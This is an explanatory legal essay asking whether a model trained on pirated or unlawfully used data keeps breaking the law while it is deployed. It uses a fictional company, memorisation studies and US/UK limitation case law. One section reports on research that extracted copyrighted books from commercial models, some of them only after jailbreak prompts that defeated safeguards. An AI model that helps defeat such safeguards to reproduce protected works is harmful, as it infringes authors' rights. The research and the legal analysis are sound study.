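# Does an unlawfully trained model keep violating the law while it remains deployed?

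## How a model comes to be trained unlawfully and what happens to it afterwards

An unlawfully trained model is an artificial intelligence model whose developer broke a law or a contract while gathering the training data or training on it. The law may be copyright, which gives authors control over the copying of their works; data protection law, which limits what a company may do with information about people; or consumer law, which forbids deceiving customers. The contract may be a website's terms of use. Training takes weeks or months, but the developer may then sell access to the model for years. Lawyers disagree about whether the developer keeps breaking the law during those years or broke it only once, at the start.

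In 2025 the AI company Anthropic settled *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit by book authors, for about $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 per work. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that the court had found the training could qualify as fair use, the US defence that excuses some unlicensed copying. Liability came from how the company had obtained the books, hundreds of thousands of which were pirated.

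A fictional case helps to separate the issues. Larkfield runs a photo-storage app. In June 2021 it downloads a large collection of pirated books, copies its users' photographs without their consent, and trains a single model on both. In November 2022 it opens the model to the public as a paid online service, and it has served the same weights ever since. In December 2026 a novelist whose books were in the collection and a user whose photographs were in the app sue Larkfield. The case does not specify a country because the answer may differ between the United States and Europe.

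### From the first download to the last copy

*Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2025) divides the making and use of such a model into eight stages, beginning with the author writing the book. Larkfield becomes involved at the third stage, when it collects the data.

**Collecting.** Downloading a book makes a copy of it. Copying without permission is the most basic form of copyright infringement, which means doing something that only the copyright owner may do or allow. If the source was a website whose terms forbid automated collection, the firm may also have broken a contract. *Position* (Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues, 2026) argues that a contract claim can succeed even where an exception to copyright covers the copying. Other laws apply to the photographs. In the European Union, the firm needs a legal basis for any use of personal data. In the United States,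 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, brought a case on similar facts against Everalbum, a photo-storage company that had trained a face recognition algorithm on its users' pictures. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) recounts the allegations that the company misled users about their control over that use and led them to believe that closing an account deleted their photos.

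Before training, engineers move the raw files between storage systems, convert them to other formats and filter out what they do not want. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) treats these steps as further copying. It adds that edited versions may infringe the separate right to make adaptations, and that removing an author's name or a title may break a rule against removing such information. Deleting the files afterwards does not undo any of this. Developers who want to stay within the law also find it hard to check data at this scale. One person interviewed for *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (2026) spoke of "the impossibility of knowing what is legal data and what's illegal data".

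**Training.** A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. The Copyright Office illustrates this with 2x + 5, which has the form ax + b and the parameters 2 and 5. Changing them to 4 and 7 means that an input of 1 gives 11 instead of 7. A modern model has billions of parameters, known together as its weights, which start out random. The training software runs a batch of examples through the model, measures how far its outputs are from the expected ones, shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats. With text, the task is usually to predict the next word. For example, given "In the", the model should produce "summer".

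To train the model quickly, the developer copies the whole dataset to fast storage, and the machines make temporary copies of each batch. The Copyright Office thinks even temporary copies may last long enough to infringe, depending on the hardware and software. Training on the photographs is itself a use of personal data, which European law calls processing.

Training is also expensive. Lee and colleagues report that BLOOM, an openly available language model with 176 billion parameters, took three and a half months to train on 384 specialised processors, at an estimated computing cost of $2 million to $5 million. Wilf-Townsend cites an estimate of about $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4. A developer that has spent that much has a strong reason to keep the model, even if it later discovers a problem with the data.

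**Storing the weights.** Training produces a file of numbers, the weights, and the model can run from that file without the training data. Larkfield could have erased every book and photograph in July 2021 and the model would have worked just as before. LaLonde's *Explaining model disgorgement* compares this to wanting the butter back from a baked cake. Some of the data may also survive in the file through memorisation, which means that a near-exact copy of a substantial part of a training item can be reconstructed from the weights. Whether keeping the file breaks a law depends partly on whether this has happened, and partly on whether the law forbids keeping an unlawful copy as well as making one.

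Lee and colleagues call a model by itself "an inert artifact". Someone has to deploy it, which means making it available for use, either by hosting it as a service or by releasing its weights. Larkfield hosts its model, so it copies the weights onto servers and copies them again whenever it adds machines. The Copyright Office sees a strong argument that, if the weights hold a protected work, copying them copies the work too.

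**Answering users.** When a user types a request (a prompt), the servers run it through the weights and return an output. An output that reproduces a page of the novel may infringe copyright in its own right, and an output about an identifiable person may be a new use of that person's data. A host can block some of these outputs with an output filter, which is software that leaves the weights unchanged. Lee and colleagues describe filtering near-copies as imperfect.

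**Fine-tuning** is further training of an existing model on new data, which produces another model. The new data can introduce new violations, and the new model retains much of what the original weights held. The second model often has a different developer. For example, LMSYS Org built Vicuna by fine-tuning Meta's Llama.

Some developers upload their weights for anyone to download. If the weights contain protected works, this may infringe the right to distribute copies to the public. Release is also practically irreversible, because a developer can publish a corrected version but cannot recall the copies people already have. The Copyright Office cites a count of more than six million downloads of one version of Meta's Llama 3 in a single month. Larkfield has never released its weights, so it can still switch the model off.

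### Four possible answers

The wrong may have ended with training. Larkfield copied the books and photographs in June 2021, and now it only runs a file of numbers. Utsunomiya and colleagues hold that an infringement is complete at the moment of copying, and they compare a developer who later deletes the data to a thief who has still committed theft after returning the goods. They mean this to warn developers who hope that a technical fix will remove their liability. But the premise can also help a developer, because if the wrong was over in 2021, a claimant in 2026 may be too late to sue.

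The novelist can reply that the model itself is, or contains, the unlawful thing. In copyright terms, the weights would be an infringing copy, meaning a copy whose making infringes. The Copyright Office accepts this only where a model has retained substantial protected expression from the work. Utsunomiya and colleagues apply the idea more broadly, arguing that the expression stays in the weights and someone with the right tools could recover it. That seems too hasty, since how much anyone can recover is disputed and may vary by model and by book. If courts accepted the broader version, the effects would be severe. Lee and colleagues call a ruling that models themselves infringe an existential threat to many developers. For the photographs, the matching question is whether the weights still contain personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection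 authorities, addressed this in an opinion after the Irish authority asked when a model counts as anonymous (EDPB 2024).

Alternatively, each later use may be a new wrong, as when Larkfield copies the weights again, returns another infringing answer, or processes the user's data again to run the service. For the books, this partly depends on the previous answer, since copying the weights copies the novel only if the weights contain it. The novelist can more easily show that an output infringes, by comparing it with the book. Data protection law offers the user a different route, because the EDPB's opinion considers the legal basis for deploying a model separately from the legal basis for developing it. According to *Processing Personal Data in the Context of AI Models*, the opinion leaves authorities to judge case by case how far unlawful development affects later use. If the developer has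 made the model anonymous, the earlier breach should not affect the model's operation.

The last possibility is that the violation has ended but a remedy may still apply to the model it produced. Wilf-Townsend describes the usual response to data violations as a fine, destruction of the data and an enforceable promise to behave differently. Because none of these affects the model, the FTC has since 2019 ordered several companies to destroy models built with unlawfully obtained or used data. This remedy is called model deletion or algorithmic disgorgement, after the older remedy that makes a wrongdoer hand over the gains from a wrong. On this view, nobody has to show that the model itself is unlawful or that the violation continues. Wilf-Townsend objects that the FTC's wording covers any model trained even in part on such data, so a company could lose a very valuable model over data that contributed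 almost nothing to it.

More than one of these can be true of the same model. For example, Larkfield might have finished infringing the novelist's copyright in 2021 and still be misusing the photographs every day.

### What depends on the answer

Time limits come first because they can end the case before a court considers anything else. A limitation period is the time after a wrong within which a claimant must sue. Larkfield trained its model five and a half years before the suit and launched it just over four years before. If the period is three years, as it is for copyright claims in the United States, and runs from the act itself, the claimants can no longer sue over the copying of June 2021 or the launch. But if each use is a new wrong, they can still sue over every use since December 2023. Showing that the weights contain the novel would not be enough, since the novelist would also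 need to show an unlawful act within the period.

The answer also affects damages, the money a court awards for a wrong. If the only wrong was the copying in 2021, the novelist's loss may be little more than an unpaid licence fee, but four years of unlawful service would support a larger claim. A court that looks at the firm's gains could award more even if the wrong is over. Utsunomiya and colleagues count among those gains the licensing costs a developer avoided and its head start over competitors.

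An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. Injunctions mostly address future conduct, so a court has little to stop if the claimant can point only to an act that ended in 2021. Many disputes end instead in a consent order, which a court or agency issues on terms the parties have agreed, usually without deciding who was right. The Copyright Office cites one between Anthropic and the music publisher Concord, which requires Anthropic to maintain guardrails designed to prevent infringing outputs. Such an order deals with what users see. To get an order that covers the weights themselves, the novelist would need to show either that they contain the books or that the remedy extends to whatever the copying produced. European data protection authorities have more options. CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024*, a law firm's summary, lists fines, temporary limits on processing, erasure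 of some or all of the dataset, and an order to retrain the model.

Suppose another company buys Larkfield's weights in 2027. If the wrong ended with training, the buyer took no part in it, though a company that bought the whole firm would also take on its liabilities. If the weights contain the novel, the buyer may infringe by copying them, and the Copyright Office says the same of other parties that had no part in the training. In Europe the buyer also has to look into how the model was developed, because the EDPB expects authorities to ask whether a new operator did so.

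*Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes that judges extend the consequences to successor models. Once a court has held that training one model infringed copyright, it would presume that any model derived mainly from that model's outputs or distilled weights is tainted too. The later developer could rebut this presumption by proving that its sources were independent and lawful, or that it had rebuilt the model to cure the problem. The presumption is not existing law. The burden would fall on the later developer because it has the training records and the copyright holder does not.

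## What training data leaves behind in model weights

Training on a novel can change a model's weights in two ways. The model may become able to reproduce passages of the novel. The novel also slightly improves the model's general abilities, such as writing dialogue or keeping track of a plot, and this leaves no passage to recover. Photographs can have the same two effects. Larkfield's model might hold a recoverable picture of one of its users, or it might only have become a little better at telling faces apart. Researchers can test for recoverable text fairly well, but tracing a general ability back to a particular book or photograph is much harder.

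### What counts as memorisation

*The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) defines memorisation as when a near-exact copy of a substantial part of one training item can be recovered from a model. In one of its examples, researchers typed the name "Ann Graham Lotz" into Stable Diffusion and got a slightly grainy version of a photograph of her from the training data, which shows that the model had memorised it. In another, a ChatGPT user got pictures of Darth Vader having a bicycle accident in Telford, an English town. These pictures are not memorisation because no training image shows that scene, although the recognisable character may be a separate copyright problem.

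Three terms describe how a copy of training data can be obtained from a model. Reconstruction means obtaining it by any method. Regurgitation means that the model outputs it, whether or not the user wanted it. Extraction means that a user deliberately obtains it. A model can only regurgitate what it has already memorised, so memorisation happens during training rather than when a user enters a prompt.

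The economist Tyler Cowen has mocked this reasoning. He wrote that with precise enough instructions for measuring a toothpick, you could find that day's *New York Times* in it, and asked why not sue the toothpick company. Cooper and Grimmelmann reply that all the information in Cowen's example comes from the instructions. When a model continues a newspaper article past the end of the prompt, the words it adds are not in the prompt, so they must have come from the weights.

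Nobody can identify which weights store a given passage, because each weight contributes to many outputs and the model has no index. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) describes the weights as storing statistical relationships, which for a memorised work are strong enough that the model could often generate it. The paper adds that "memorisation" is only a technical label, not a comparison with how people memorise. A German court and a British court have disagreed, in cases about different models, over whether weights can legally be a copy.

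### The probability of extracting a passage

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software usually draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore produce a memorised passage on one try and something else on the next. Cooper and Grimmelmann compare this to a jukebox that still contains the chosen record but plays it only half the time.

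Because of this randomness, researchers measure how likely a passage is to come out. A common test takes 100 tokens from a book, gives the model the first 50, and works out the probability that it will continue with exactly the next 50. Let q₁ be the probability of the first correct token, q₂ the probability of the second once the first is in place, and so on. The probability of the whole passage is the product:

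p = q₁ × q₂ × … × q₅₀

The tester does not have to generate anything to find p. Running the real passage through the model once gives all 50 probabilities.

Suppose the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.9. Then p is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, so a single try will probably fail, but a user can try again. If the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 60% for 176 tries. If each token has a probability of 0.99 instead, p is about 0.6, so a single try has about the same chance. At 0.5 per token, p is less than one in a quadrillion, and no realistic number of tries would help.

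The formula gives the chance that the passage appears among the outputs. A user who does not own the book would still not know which of the 176 outputs contained it.

### Books in open-weight models

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to 200 books and 14 models whose weights anyone can download. The books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 titles that spread through file-sharing and that Meta and others used for training. The researchers picked half of the 200 at random. The other half included well-known books, obscure ones, and works by authors who were suing Meta.

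For each book, the researchers tested a 100-token passage, then moved forward ten characters and tested again, which gave roughly 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*. They counted a passage as extractable if p was at least 0.1%, or one try in a thousand. The 50 tokens need an average probability of about 87% each to reach that level.

Most models had memorised little or nothing of most books. On average, the test could extract only about 0.6% of sampled Books3 passages from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B (70 billion parameters). Yet the same model had memorised essentially all of George Orwell's *1984*. The table shows how much of two other books is in passages with at least the stated chance of being generated in a single try. *Sandman Slim* is by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta.

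| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
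| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

All three models had both books in their training data, so training on a book does not show whether the model has memorised it. This counts against the broad claim by Utsunomiya and colleagues that a work's expression stays in the weights. It also means that Larkfield's novelist would need a test of Larkfield's model on her own book.

The figures depend on prompt length. The test covered about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* in Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. A test with short prompts may therefore miss much of the text that longer prompts would reveal.

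Cooper and colleagues also checked that the test did not flag text a model had never seen. They ran it on Phi 4, which Microsoft had not trained on whole copyrighted books, and in one Books3 title found only widely quoted passages, such as verses from the King James Bible. They also tested Llama models on books published in 2025, after Meta finished collecting training data. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, nothing in those books came near the threshold. These controls make the positive results convincing. The researchers think the threshold is so strict that they undercounted.

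Extracting a book 50 tokens at a time is impractical because the user must already have half of it to prompt for the other half. Cooper and colleagues therefore tried to recover *Harry Potter* in full. They gave Llama 3.1 70B the first few words and let it continue from its own output, adding only chapter headings. They always chose the most likely continuation they could find rather than sampling at random. The result scored 0.992 for similarity to the book, where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers call this an extreme case that does not represent most of the books they tested.

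### Books in commercial services

*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested whether books could still be extracted from models protected by output filters and other safeguards. In August and September 2025, the researchers tried 13 books on four commercial models. They could not see token probabilities through these services, so they compared the generated text with the real book. They counted only near-verbatim blocks of at least 100 words that appeared in the same order as in the book.

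Researchers recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from xAI's Grok 3 and 4.0% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Only Claude and GPT-4.1 required a jailbreak, a prompt designed to defeat safeguards. Claude also produced more than 94% of *1984* and of two out-of-copyright books. Extracting the *Harry Potter* text cost from under $2 for the GPT-4.1 fragment to about $120 for the nearly complete text from Claude.

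Most of the other attempts recovered 10% or less. Extraction failed on all four models for one novel, *The Duchess War*, and for a control novel published after the companies had trained the models. Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each model and mostly report the best run, so the percentages can't be used to rank the four companies. Small percentages can still amount to a lot of text. The 4.0% from GPT-4.1 was about 3,200 words, and the 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* from Grok 3 was about 3,700.

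GPT-4.1 refused to continue past the end of the first chapter. Ahmed and colleagues point out that a refusal does not show that the rest of the book is missing from the weights. If Larkfield's service refuses to recite the novel, that is good evidence of what its customers receive but poor evidence of what the weights contain.

### What makes a model memorise more

Repetition is one of the main causes of memorisation. A passage that appears many times in the training data shifts the weights in the same direction many times. Cooper and Grimmelmann cite an experiment on a model with 1.5 billion parameters that measured memorisation of around 1%, and 0.1% when the developers had first removed duplicates. Repetition probably explains some of the results for famous books, which people quote and copy all over the internet. The seven largest models in the open-weight study had all memorised the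 same two parts of *Beloved*, and both contain well-known quotations.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on increasing amounts of web text with duplicates removed. As the data grew, they could extract a smaller share of it, until the rate was the same as for text the models had never seen. At that point, the remaining successful extractions came from the models' general ability to predict text. They also argue that an output does not by itself prove memorisation, since a model can correctly answer a sum that was not in its training data. This caution is reasonable for short or predictable text, but applies much less to thousands of consecutive words from a novel, especially when nothing was extracted from the control books.

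Larger models generally memorise more, though not for every book. In the table above, Pythia 12B has memorised more of *Sandman Slim* at the 50% level than Llama 3.1 70B, which is almost six times its size. The developer's choices also affect how much a model memorises. Llama 3.1 70B memorised about 49% of *The Alchemist*, while two models of similar size, from DeepSeek and Alibaba, memorised about 4% and 6%. A developer can lower the risk of memorisation before training, most simply by removing duplicates from the data.

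### Whether the weights are too small to hold copies

A model can contain copies of some of its training data even though it is usually far smaller than that data, because it does not have to divide its space equally among the training examples. Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, said that his company had turned two billion images, totaling 100,000 gigabytes, into a file of two to four gigabytes. That averages one or two bytes per image, which is not enough to store even a thumbnail, yet a version of that model produced the photograph of Ann Graham Lotz.

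Morris and colleagues measured how much information a language model's weights can store. They trained small models on random sequences of tokens, which contain no grammar or facts to learn, so a model can predict them only by storing them. They drew each token from a list of 2,048 equally likely ones, so identifying it takes 11 bits. If the trained model gives the right token a probability of 0.9, identifying it takes only about 0.15 bits more, so the weights must supply the other 10.85 or so. The researchers added up these savings and enlarged the dataset until the total stopped rising, at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

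Other experiments give different figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) puts the range in earlier work at 2 to 4 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.8 in a similar test with random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports about 2 for one adapter, a small set of extra weights added in fine-tuning. Even a later round of training that takes little compute can therefore store text.

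Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits per training token, so it cannot hold all its training data. But it would have room for about 13,000 books the length of *The Great Gatsby*, or about 2,900 at the lowest estimate of capacity. The novel has about 271,000 characters, which take up some 2.2 million bits uncompressed.

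These capacity estimates are rough, because they come from much smaller models and because no useful model would use all its capacity to store copies. Cooper and Grimmelmann cite an estimate that stored training text took up about 10% of the capacity of one model with 6 billion parameters. Limited capacity means that a model can't contain everything in its training data, but it doesn't refute a novelist's claim that the model contains one particular book.

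### Influence that leaves nothing to extract

Ahmed and colleagues recovered none of *A Game of Thrones* from GPT-4.1 by their measure, but the model wrote its own version of the opening scene, with the same characters facing the same pale figures in the forest. They saw similar borrowing of plots, themes and names in the output of all four models, though they did not measure it. Cooper and Grimmelmann treat memorisation as one end of a continuum, and a retelling like this falls somewhere in the middle. Further from memorisation are abilities that draw a little from each of many training items, such as knowing how long a cat's whiskers should be. They therefore reject the idea that AI output is a collage of pieces from the training data.

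An extraction test looks for particular words or images, so it cannot measure this wider influence. A negative result does not even rule out memorisation, because a better method may succeed later. Cooper and Grimmelmann compare this to the papyrus scrolls that Vesuvius buried in 79 CE, which held their text for centuries before scanning and machine learning made some of it readable. They know of no method that can guarantee a model has not memorised something it trained on.

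Membership inference is a more sensitive test. It is used to determine whether an item was in the training data, usually by checking whether the model predicts the item unusually well. In some of their experiments, Morris and colleagues could identify training items with a score of 0.97, where guessing scores 0.5, even though they could not extract any of them. The method stops working as the training data grows relative to the model, and they predict that for today's large language models it would do no better than guessing on an average item. Even a successful test shows only that the item left a trace, not what it contributed to the model's abilities.

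A researcher could measure that contribution by training a second model without the item and comparing the two. For a single novel among millions of documents, the difference would probably be too small to detect, because two training runs on identical data already produce different models. Leaving out a whole category of data could make an obvious difference. All the users' photographs together may account for most of the Larkfield model's ability to recognise faces, even if one user's photographs had no measurable effect. An extraction test could still recover none of the photographs.

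## How the law tells a continuing wrong from a past wrong with lasting effects

Larkfield still earns money in 2026 from a model it trained in 2021, but continuing to profit from a wrong does not always count as a new one. Courts faced this problem long before AI, in disputes over jobs, films and oil spills, because a limitation period usually starts when the wrong happens. They distinguish between a finished act with lasting effects, a series of separate acts, and one unbroken wrong. The category affects whether a claimant can sue and how far back the claim can go.

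### A finished act with lasting effects

In 1974 Delaware State College refused tenure to Columbus Ricks, a Black Liberian professor. On June 26 the college told him that he could work for one more year under a final contract, which ended on June 30, 1975. Ricks believed that the college had refused him because of his national origin, and he sued in September 1977. He had three years to bring one of his claims. That claim was on time if the three years ran from his last day at work, but about ten weeks late if they ran from the June 1974 notice.

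In *Delaware State College v. Ricks* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court held, five to four, that the time limit for filing a claim ran from when the college notified Ricks that it had denied him tenure. The Court reasoned that losing his job was a delayed but inevitable consequence of that decision, and Ricks had not alleged any later discrimination. To challenge the dismissal itself, he would have had to show that the college dismissed him in a different way from other professors it had denied tenure.

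The UK Supreme Court took the same approach to physical damage. In December 2011, at least 40,000 barrels of oil leaked over about six hours from a Shell installation about 120 kilometres off Nigeria. The parties agreed to assume that some of the oil reached the coast within weeks. Two landowners sued just under six years later, then tried in April 2018 to replace one defendant with another Shell company. By then the six-year English limit had passed. They argued that the nuisance, meaning an undue interference with the use of their land, continued every day that the oil stayed there.

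Lord Burrows (2023), in *Jalla and another v Shell International Trading and Shipping Co Ltd*, rejected for a unanimous court the argument that a wrong continues for as long as its damage remains. He gave the example of water that escapes once, floods a field on day 1 and still covers it on day 1000. The owner has one claim, which dates from day 1 and covers future losses as well as past ones. If each wet day created a new claim, the limitation period would keep restarting until someone drained the field. The wrong would also change from flooding the land to failing to restore it.

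An old act can lead to a new claim if it causes new damage. Burrows discussed a Victorian case in which coal mining made a claimant's land subside in 1868 and again in 1882, although the miners had done no more digging. This kind of claim requires damage, and the House of Lords allowed a claim for the second subsidence because it was separate damage. The Nigerian landowners could not rely on this case because they were complaining about the same oil on the same land.

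### A series of separate acts

Paula Petrella inherited the copyright in a 1963 screenplay about the boxer Jake LaMotta. She claimed that MGM's film *Raging Bull*, released in 1980, infringed it. Her lawyer first wrote to MGM in 1998, but she did not sue until January 2009. US copyright law gives an owner three years to sue after a claim "accrues", or arises, so she sought relief only for what MGM had done since January 2006. MGM argued that she had waited too long to sue even for that period.

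The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Petrella in *Petrella v. Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer, Inc.* (2014). Justice Ginsburg explained that each reproduction or distribution of an infringing work is a new wrong with its own three-year period for suing, a rule called separate accrual. MGM could keep what it had earned before 2006, but Petrella could still sue over its sales from then on.

Justice Breyer warned in dissent that an owner could exploit this rule by waiting until the defendant's risky investment had paid off, suing for three years of profits, and suing again every three years until the copyright expired. The majority replied that an owner who wins the first case will probably get an injunction against further infringement. Judges can also consider the owner's delay when deciding on an injunction or calculating profits.

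Under separate accrual, a new act does not revive claims over old ones. The same opinion gives the example of an employer that missed a series of payments to a pension fund. The fund's trustees sued just over six years after the first missed payment, so the six-year limit barred their claim to that payment but not to the later ones. The opinion also cites a rule from organised-crime law that a claimant cannot use a new act as a "bootstrap" to recover for injuries from earlier acts.

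### One unbroken wrong

The U.S. Supreme Court's *National Railroad Passenger Corporation v. Morgan* (2002) involved both separate acts and a continuing wrong. Morgan, a Black employee of Amtrak, complained of individual acts of discrimination and of a racially hostile workplace throughout his employment. Employees had to file such complaints within 180 or 300 days. The Court held that the filing period for an individual act, such as a refusal to promote someone, began on the date of that act.

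The Court treated a hostile workplace as a single wrong because it builds up from many incidents, and one incident may be too minor to justify a claim. Friedman writes in *Continuing Violations After Morgan* that under this continuing violation doctrine, an employee's claim can cover earlier incidents as long as one act of harassment falls within the filing period.

English law also recognises continuing wrongs. Burrows describes most nuisances as continuing, including regular noise, smoke and smells. The defendant must be responsible for repeated activity or an ongoing state of affairs outside the claimant's land that keeps interfering with it. In one of his examples, the roots of a London council's tree drew water from the soil under a block of flats and cracked the building. The council had to pay the owner about £570,000 for strengthening the foundations. The nuisance was continuing because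 the tree kept taking water, whereas Shell's pipe had stopped leaking after six hours.

When a wrong is continuing, a US employee with a hostile-workplace claim can include incidents from before the filing period. An English landowner suffering a continuing nuisance gets a new claim each day, but can recover only for the last six years. Larkfield's novelist would therefore need the US rule to claim for the copying of June 2021. The reasoning behind that rule does not fit her case well, because she could have sued over one unauthorised copy of her novel on its own.

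### How the forbidden act sets the time limit

Whether a wrong can continue depends largely on which act the statute forbids. A company breaks a ban on copying only when it makes a copy, but it can break a ban on possession or use for as long as it keeps or uses the item. US copyright law gives authors control over reproducing, adapting and distributing their works, among other acts, but it has no general ban on keeping or using an unlawful copy. UK law also forbids possessing an infringing copy in the course of business, if the possessor knows or has reason to believe it infringes. A US company could therefore leave a pirated book on a disk for ten years without infringing again, while a British company might infringe throughout that time.

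Other laws are worded to cover more of what a company does with a finished model. European data protection law regulates the "processing" of personal data, which includes storing and using it. Under US consumer law, each day a company fails to obey a final FTC order can count as a separate violation.

Some laws apply to a product because of how it was made. The EU Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 defines "infringing goods" as goods whose design, characteristics, functioning, production process or marketing significantly benefits from an unlawfully acquired, used or disclosed trade secret. Goods can therefore meet the definition without containing the secret. Offering such goods for sale, or storing them for that purpose, is itself an unlawful use of the secret if the seller knew or ought to have known of the earlier unlawful use.

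Suppose Larkfield had trained its model on a competitor's stolen engineering files. The competitor could argue that the model's functioning significantly benefits from those files, even if nobody could extract a page of them. The competitor would also have to persuade a court that model weights, or a service that runs them, count as "goods". If it succeeded, Larkfield would commit a new unlawful act whenever it offered the model for sale, however long ago the theft took place.

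US patent law has a similar rule for products made by a patented process. Under section 271(g) of the Patent Act, a company can infringe by importing, selling or using such a product in the United States, even if someone else ran the process abroad. The rule no longer applies if later processing materially changes the product, or if the product becomes a trivial and nonessential part of something else. The patent owner can recover only for infringements in the six years before the suit. Section 271(g) would probably not cover model weights, because the federal appeals court for patents held in *Bayer v. Housey* (2003) that the section covers manufactured physical goods, not information.

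These laws weaken the argument that any product of unlawful copying is automatically unlawful. When lawmakers wanted a product to be unlawful because of how it was made, they said so and limited the rule, for example to products that benefit significantly from a trade secret or have not been materially changed. US copyright law has no such rule for products that merely benefited from copying. The novelist therefore needs to show that the weights contain a copy of her book or that Larkfield has made some other new copy.

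The verb in a statute is not always decisive. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 forbids using a misappropriated secret as well as acquiring it, so a company could break the law every day by using the secret. But the Act treats a continuing misappropriation as a single claim, and the owner must sue within three years of when it discovered the misappropriation or should have. If the competitor learned in January 2022 that Larkfield was using its files, it would have had to sue by January 2025, even if Larkfield still uses them today. A copyright owner who learned of copying at the same time could still sue over copies made in the last three years.

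### When the owner finds out late

Training usually happens in private, so an author may not learn for years that a company has copied her book. Most US courts apply the discovery rule, under which the limitations period starts when the owner discovers the infringement or should have discovered it with reasonable care. In *Starz v. MGM* (2022), a federal appeals court rejected the argument that *Petrella* had abolished this rule.

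Years of damages can depend on whether a copyright claim is timely. In *Warner Chappell Music, Inc. v. Nealy* (2024), Sherman Nealy sued in 2018 because his former business partner had licensed their music company's songs to Warner Chappell. The licensing went back to 2008, but Nealy said he had learned of it only in 2016. Warner Chappell argued that even if he could sue over the older infringements, he could recover money only for the three years before he sued. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three and held that a copyright owner with a timely claim can recover damages however old the infringement is.

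The Court assumed, without deciding, that the discovery rule applies to copyright, and noted that 11 federal appeals courts use it. Justice Gorsuch wrote in dissent that the Copyright Act "almost certainly does not tolerate a discovery rule". If the Court later agrees with him, many claims over old training runs will fail unless the developer committed fraud or concealed what it had done.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York applied the discovery rule to AI training in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025). The *Times* sued Microsoft and OpenAI on December 27, 2023, and a group of local newspapers sued on April 30, 2024. Both suits covered datasets that OpenAI had built and used in 2019 and 2020 to train GPT-2 and GPT-3. OpenAI called these claims "stale" and asked the court to limit the case to more recent activities, in a brief that HackerNoon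 republished as *The New York Times Cannot Sue for Conduct Occurring More than Three Years Ago*.

Judge Sidney Stein refused to dismiss the older claims. OpenAI had to show that the newspapers knew or should have known about the copying more than three years before they sued. It pointed to a November 2020 *Times* article reporting that OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on nearly a trillion words from blogs, social media and the rest of the internet. Stein held that this did not put the *Times* on notice that OpenAI had copied *Times* articles. Copyright owners have no general duty to search the internet for infringements, and a large publisher has no stricter duty than anyone else.

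Stein ruled before the parties had exchanged evidence, and he left open that the evidence might support OpenAI. He did not need to decide whether a company keeps infringing while it serves a model, because the discovery rule was enough to save the older claims from dismissal. Later developers may find it harder to keep their training secret for long. Stein noted the newspapers' allegation that OpenAI became a household name only when it released ChatGPT in November 2022. An author who sues in 2026 does so after several years of publicity about AI training, but she can still argue that none of it concerned her book or the company she is suing.

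### Larkfield's timeline

The novelist sues in December 2026, so the three-year period reaches back to December 2023. The table applies the US copyright rules to each of Larkfield's acts and leaves aside fair use, which might excuse some of them.

| When | What Larkfield did | Is the claim in time? |
|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | Downloaded the novel and trained on it | Only if she discovered it late |
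| November 2022 | Copied the weights onto servers and launched the service | Only if she discovered it late |
| November 2022 to December 2023 | Served the model and added machines | Only if she discovered it late |
| Since December 2023 | Copied the weights onto new machines | Yes, if the weights contain the novel |
| Since December 2023 | Returned passages of the novel to users | Yes |
| Since December 2023 | Kept the original weights file on a disk | No new act of copying |
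| Since December 2023 | Answered questions without reproducing the novel | No new copy, unless running the model copies weights that contain the novel |

The first three rows depend on what she knew and when. Suppose a news site published a searchable list of the pirated books in August 2023 and named Larkfield as a user of the collection. Larkfield would argue that she should have found the list then, which would have given her until August 2026 to sue. Under Stein's approach, Larkfield would also have to identify something that should have prompted her to look. If the first evidence was a leak in March 2025, she would have until March 2028, and under *Nealy* she could recover for the original copying and everything since.

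If she can't rely on late discovery, she has to rely on the new copies. If the weights contain the novel, even a routine copy that Larkfield made for a new data centre in 2025 could support a claim that the older file could not. Loading the weights into a server's memory may also count as copying. If Larkfield had used the pirated books again in 2024 to train a second model, she could sue over that copying without showing that the weights contain the novel.

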